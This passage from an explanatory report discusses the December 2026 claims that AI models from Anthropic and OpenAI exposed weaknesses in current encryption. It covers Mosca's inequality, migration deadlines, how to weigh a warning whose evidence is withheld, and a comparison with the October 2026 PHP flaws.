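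Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from what the NSA told people to stop using that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common size, were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He thought RSA might do as a stopgap (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The Financial Times reported that the research by OpenAI and Anthropic had not broken RSA-2048, a version used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). These accounts are consistent with one another, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed them.

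Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reported a price of $60,587 on 1 December and correctly stated that the lattice results did not affect Bitcoin, but the next day's warning was about a different problem. By 5 December the price had fallen 29 percent to about $43,300, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Most traders knew no more than the rest of the public, so the fall is evidence of their fear, not of what is wrong with the encryption.

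### Mosca's inequality

The NSA called for immediate action even though the official statement said there was no immediate threat. Encryption has to be replaced well before anyone can break it, because spies can copy encrypted data today and read it once they are able to. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting such data.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this in a simple formula. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that the switch to new encryption will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Data are exposed if

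*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption will take 5, and the old encryption will be broken in 12. The last records sent under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. An attacker who has stored them can read them from year 12, so they are exposed for 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years. Records sent in the first two years are safe because they need to stay secret only until year 12 or earlier. If the hospital could finish the switch in two years, no records would be exposed.

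The December announcements change *z*, which until then mostly depended on when someone would build a large quantum computer. If an ordinary computer can exploit the new weaknesses, as Valsorda thinks, attackers would not have to wait for a quantum computer. Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and no official or company has given a value for *z*. The table uses 4 years as an example and adds an online shop whose customer data need protection for only a year.

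| | Years of secrecy (*x*) | Years to switch (*y*) | Exposure if *z* is 12 | Exposure if *z* is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | 10 | 5 | 3 years | 11 years |
| Shop | 1 | 5 | None | 2 years |
| Shop with a faster switch | 1 | 2 | None | None |

The hospital had a good reason to switch before anyone mentioned AI, and the warning only makes the switch more urgent. The warning changes more for the shop, which could previously have taken up to 11 years to switch. Switching also can't protect records that have already been copied. If *z* is 4 and the hospital switches overnight, records that it sent yesterday will still be exposed for six years if someone has copied them.

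Withholding the methods keeps *z* higher, but perhaps not for long. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately. In a Reuters story that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), an unnamed source cited estimates that China's models were only 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese laboratory with equally good models might still take much longer to find the same weaknesses, or might never look for them. But keeping the methods secret for a year or two would not protect an organisation that needs five years to switch.

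### Earlier deadlines for the switch

Officials had set their deadlines before the discoveries became public. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing their old encryption, with earlier dates for their most important systems. On 27 October NIST said it would disallow the old public-key methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Mosca's inequality shows how long the old encryption would have to last under each deadline.

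| Who must switch | Deadline | Old encryption must last until, for ten-year secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 (previously several years away) | 2037 |
| Most important federal systems, for agreeing on keys | 2030 | 2040 |
| All federal systems | 2035 | 2045 |

An official who accepted the 2035 deadline either expected the old encryption to last until about 2045 or was willing to leave some less important data exposed. The federal deadline for signatures on the most important systems is 2031, a year after the deadline for keys. Signatures can usually wait a little longer because a forger gains nothing by storing them. A forgery works only while other computers still accept the old kind of signature, so the switch has to finish before *z*, but *x* hardly matters.

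On 3 December, five weeks after issuing its new timetable, NIST said that it was reassessing the old methods and would soon publish a more aggressive schedule. The most sensitive military and intelligence networks already had a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Britain kept its timetable, and the NCSC told organisations that the American advisory showed how important that timetable was.

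### Judging a warning without the evidence

The best outside evidence is Whitehouse's confirmation, because the NCSC sells no AI and he staked its reputation on the discovery being valid. But the centre learned about the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so his confirmation is a second opinion on the same discovery. The other endorsements add less. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA, but the office probably relied on the same advice. The eight technology companies endorsed a policy that made sense whether or not the discovery was valid, though one of their leaders, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". Treating all these endorsements as independent evidence would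 lead to overconfidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI could prove more without revealing their methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A company could even keep the code secret and prove the attack by recovering the private key for a new public key supplied by outside cryptographers. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it works only if the attack is practical to carry out. Green says that attacks that only speed up code-breaking are harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right thing.

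A panel could do that in private, as CIRG did for the lattice results before publication. Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. As he understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. The public is therefore in much the same position as the senators who couldn't see the missile evidence in 1960.

The companies' own deadlines are useful evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, because bringing the switch forward by years takes money and engineers' time. But AI companies are unusually attractive targets for spies, so their timetable would be too fast for many organisations. The timetable is also only a promise so far. Outsiders will be able to check part of it by July 2027, because anyone who connects to a public website can see which kind of encryption the site offers.

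Both companies also have a commercial motive to seem powerful, but this is a weak reason to doubt that the weaknesses exist. Finding flaws that human mathematicians had missed is excellent publicity for a model, and in September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be record offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). However, they named no algorithm and played down the danger, and two governments support the central claim.

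Soghoian writes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses in the old encryption. An agency using those weaknesses to read foreign messages would normally want people to keep that encryption, so the NSA's advice to abandon it is more believable than advice to keep it would be.

For an organisation with long-lived secrets, the lack of evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption mainly affects how quickly to upgrade. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing, which could cost far more and take important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, considers the switch a strategic priority, not an emergency. Other experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence of such a break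 but that businesses should still move quickly. A hospital could reasonably start with the records that must stay secret longest and test each change before relying on it.

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If the old method has a 20 percent chance of failing, the new one has a 5 percent chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If the old method is already broken, a well-built hybrid is still as safe as the new method alone. Hybrids suit people who have heard doubts about both kinds of encryption and can't see all the evidence.

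### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Six weeks earlier, word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, had leaked before fixes were ready. Security researchers found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Many people feared that attackers using AI would find the flaws before websites could be repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

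Five days after the fixes came out, no one had reported large-scale attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports, however, that attackers had broken into deliberately vulnerable servers that a researcher had set up as decoys. This was evidence that the warning was not a false alarm, because it showed what could happen to an unrepaired website. Hardly anyone collected such evidence about the year 2000 bug.

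| | PHP flaws | Weaknesses in current encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | Install an update | Replace encryption in many connected systems |
| Time needed | Hours or days for many sites | Often years |
| Does the repair reveal the flaw? | Yes, to anyone who compares the old and new code | Not directly, because the replacement uses different mathematics |
| Temporary protection | Limit access to the site | Larger RSA keys, for some systems |

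Secrecy about PHP was needed only for a short time and ended when the developers released the fixes, at which point website owners had both the evidence and the remedy. Organisations already have the remedy for the encryption flaw and can start using it without learning what the flaw is, which makes withholding the attack method easier to justify. But the secret has to last for years, and the NSA's list of encryption methods to remove gave outsiders clues on the first day. If someone published a working attack tomorrow, most organisations could not respond as the BBC did, because few banks or hospitals can disconnect from the internet until they finish switching.

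Secrecy may soon extend to the research itself. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a right to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would continue the work and that nobody can maintain "a monopoly over math".

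The companies made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Giving the NSA a first look could also make future warnings harder to check. If the agency had held that right in November, it might have stopped Anthropic from showing its lattice results to the outside panel.
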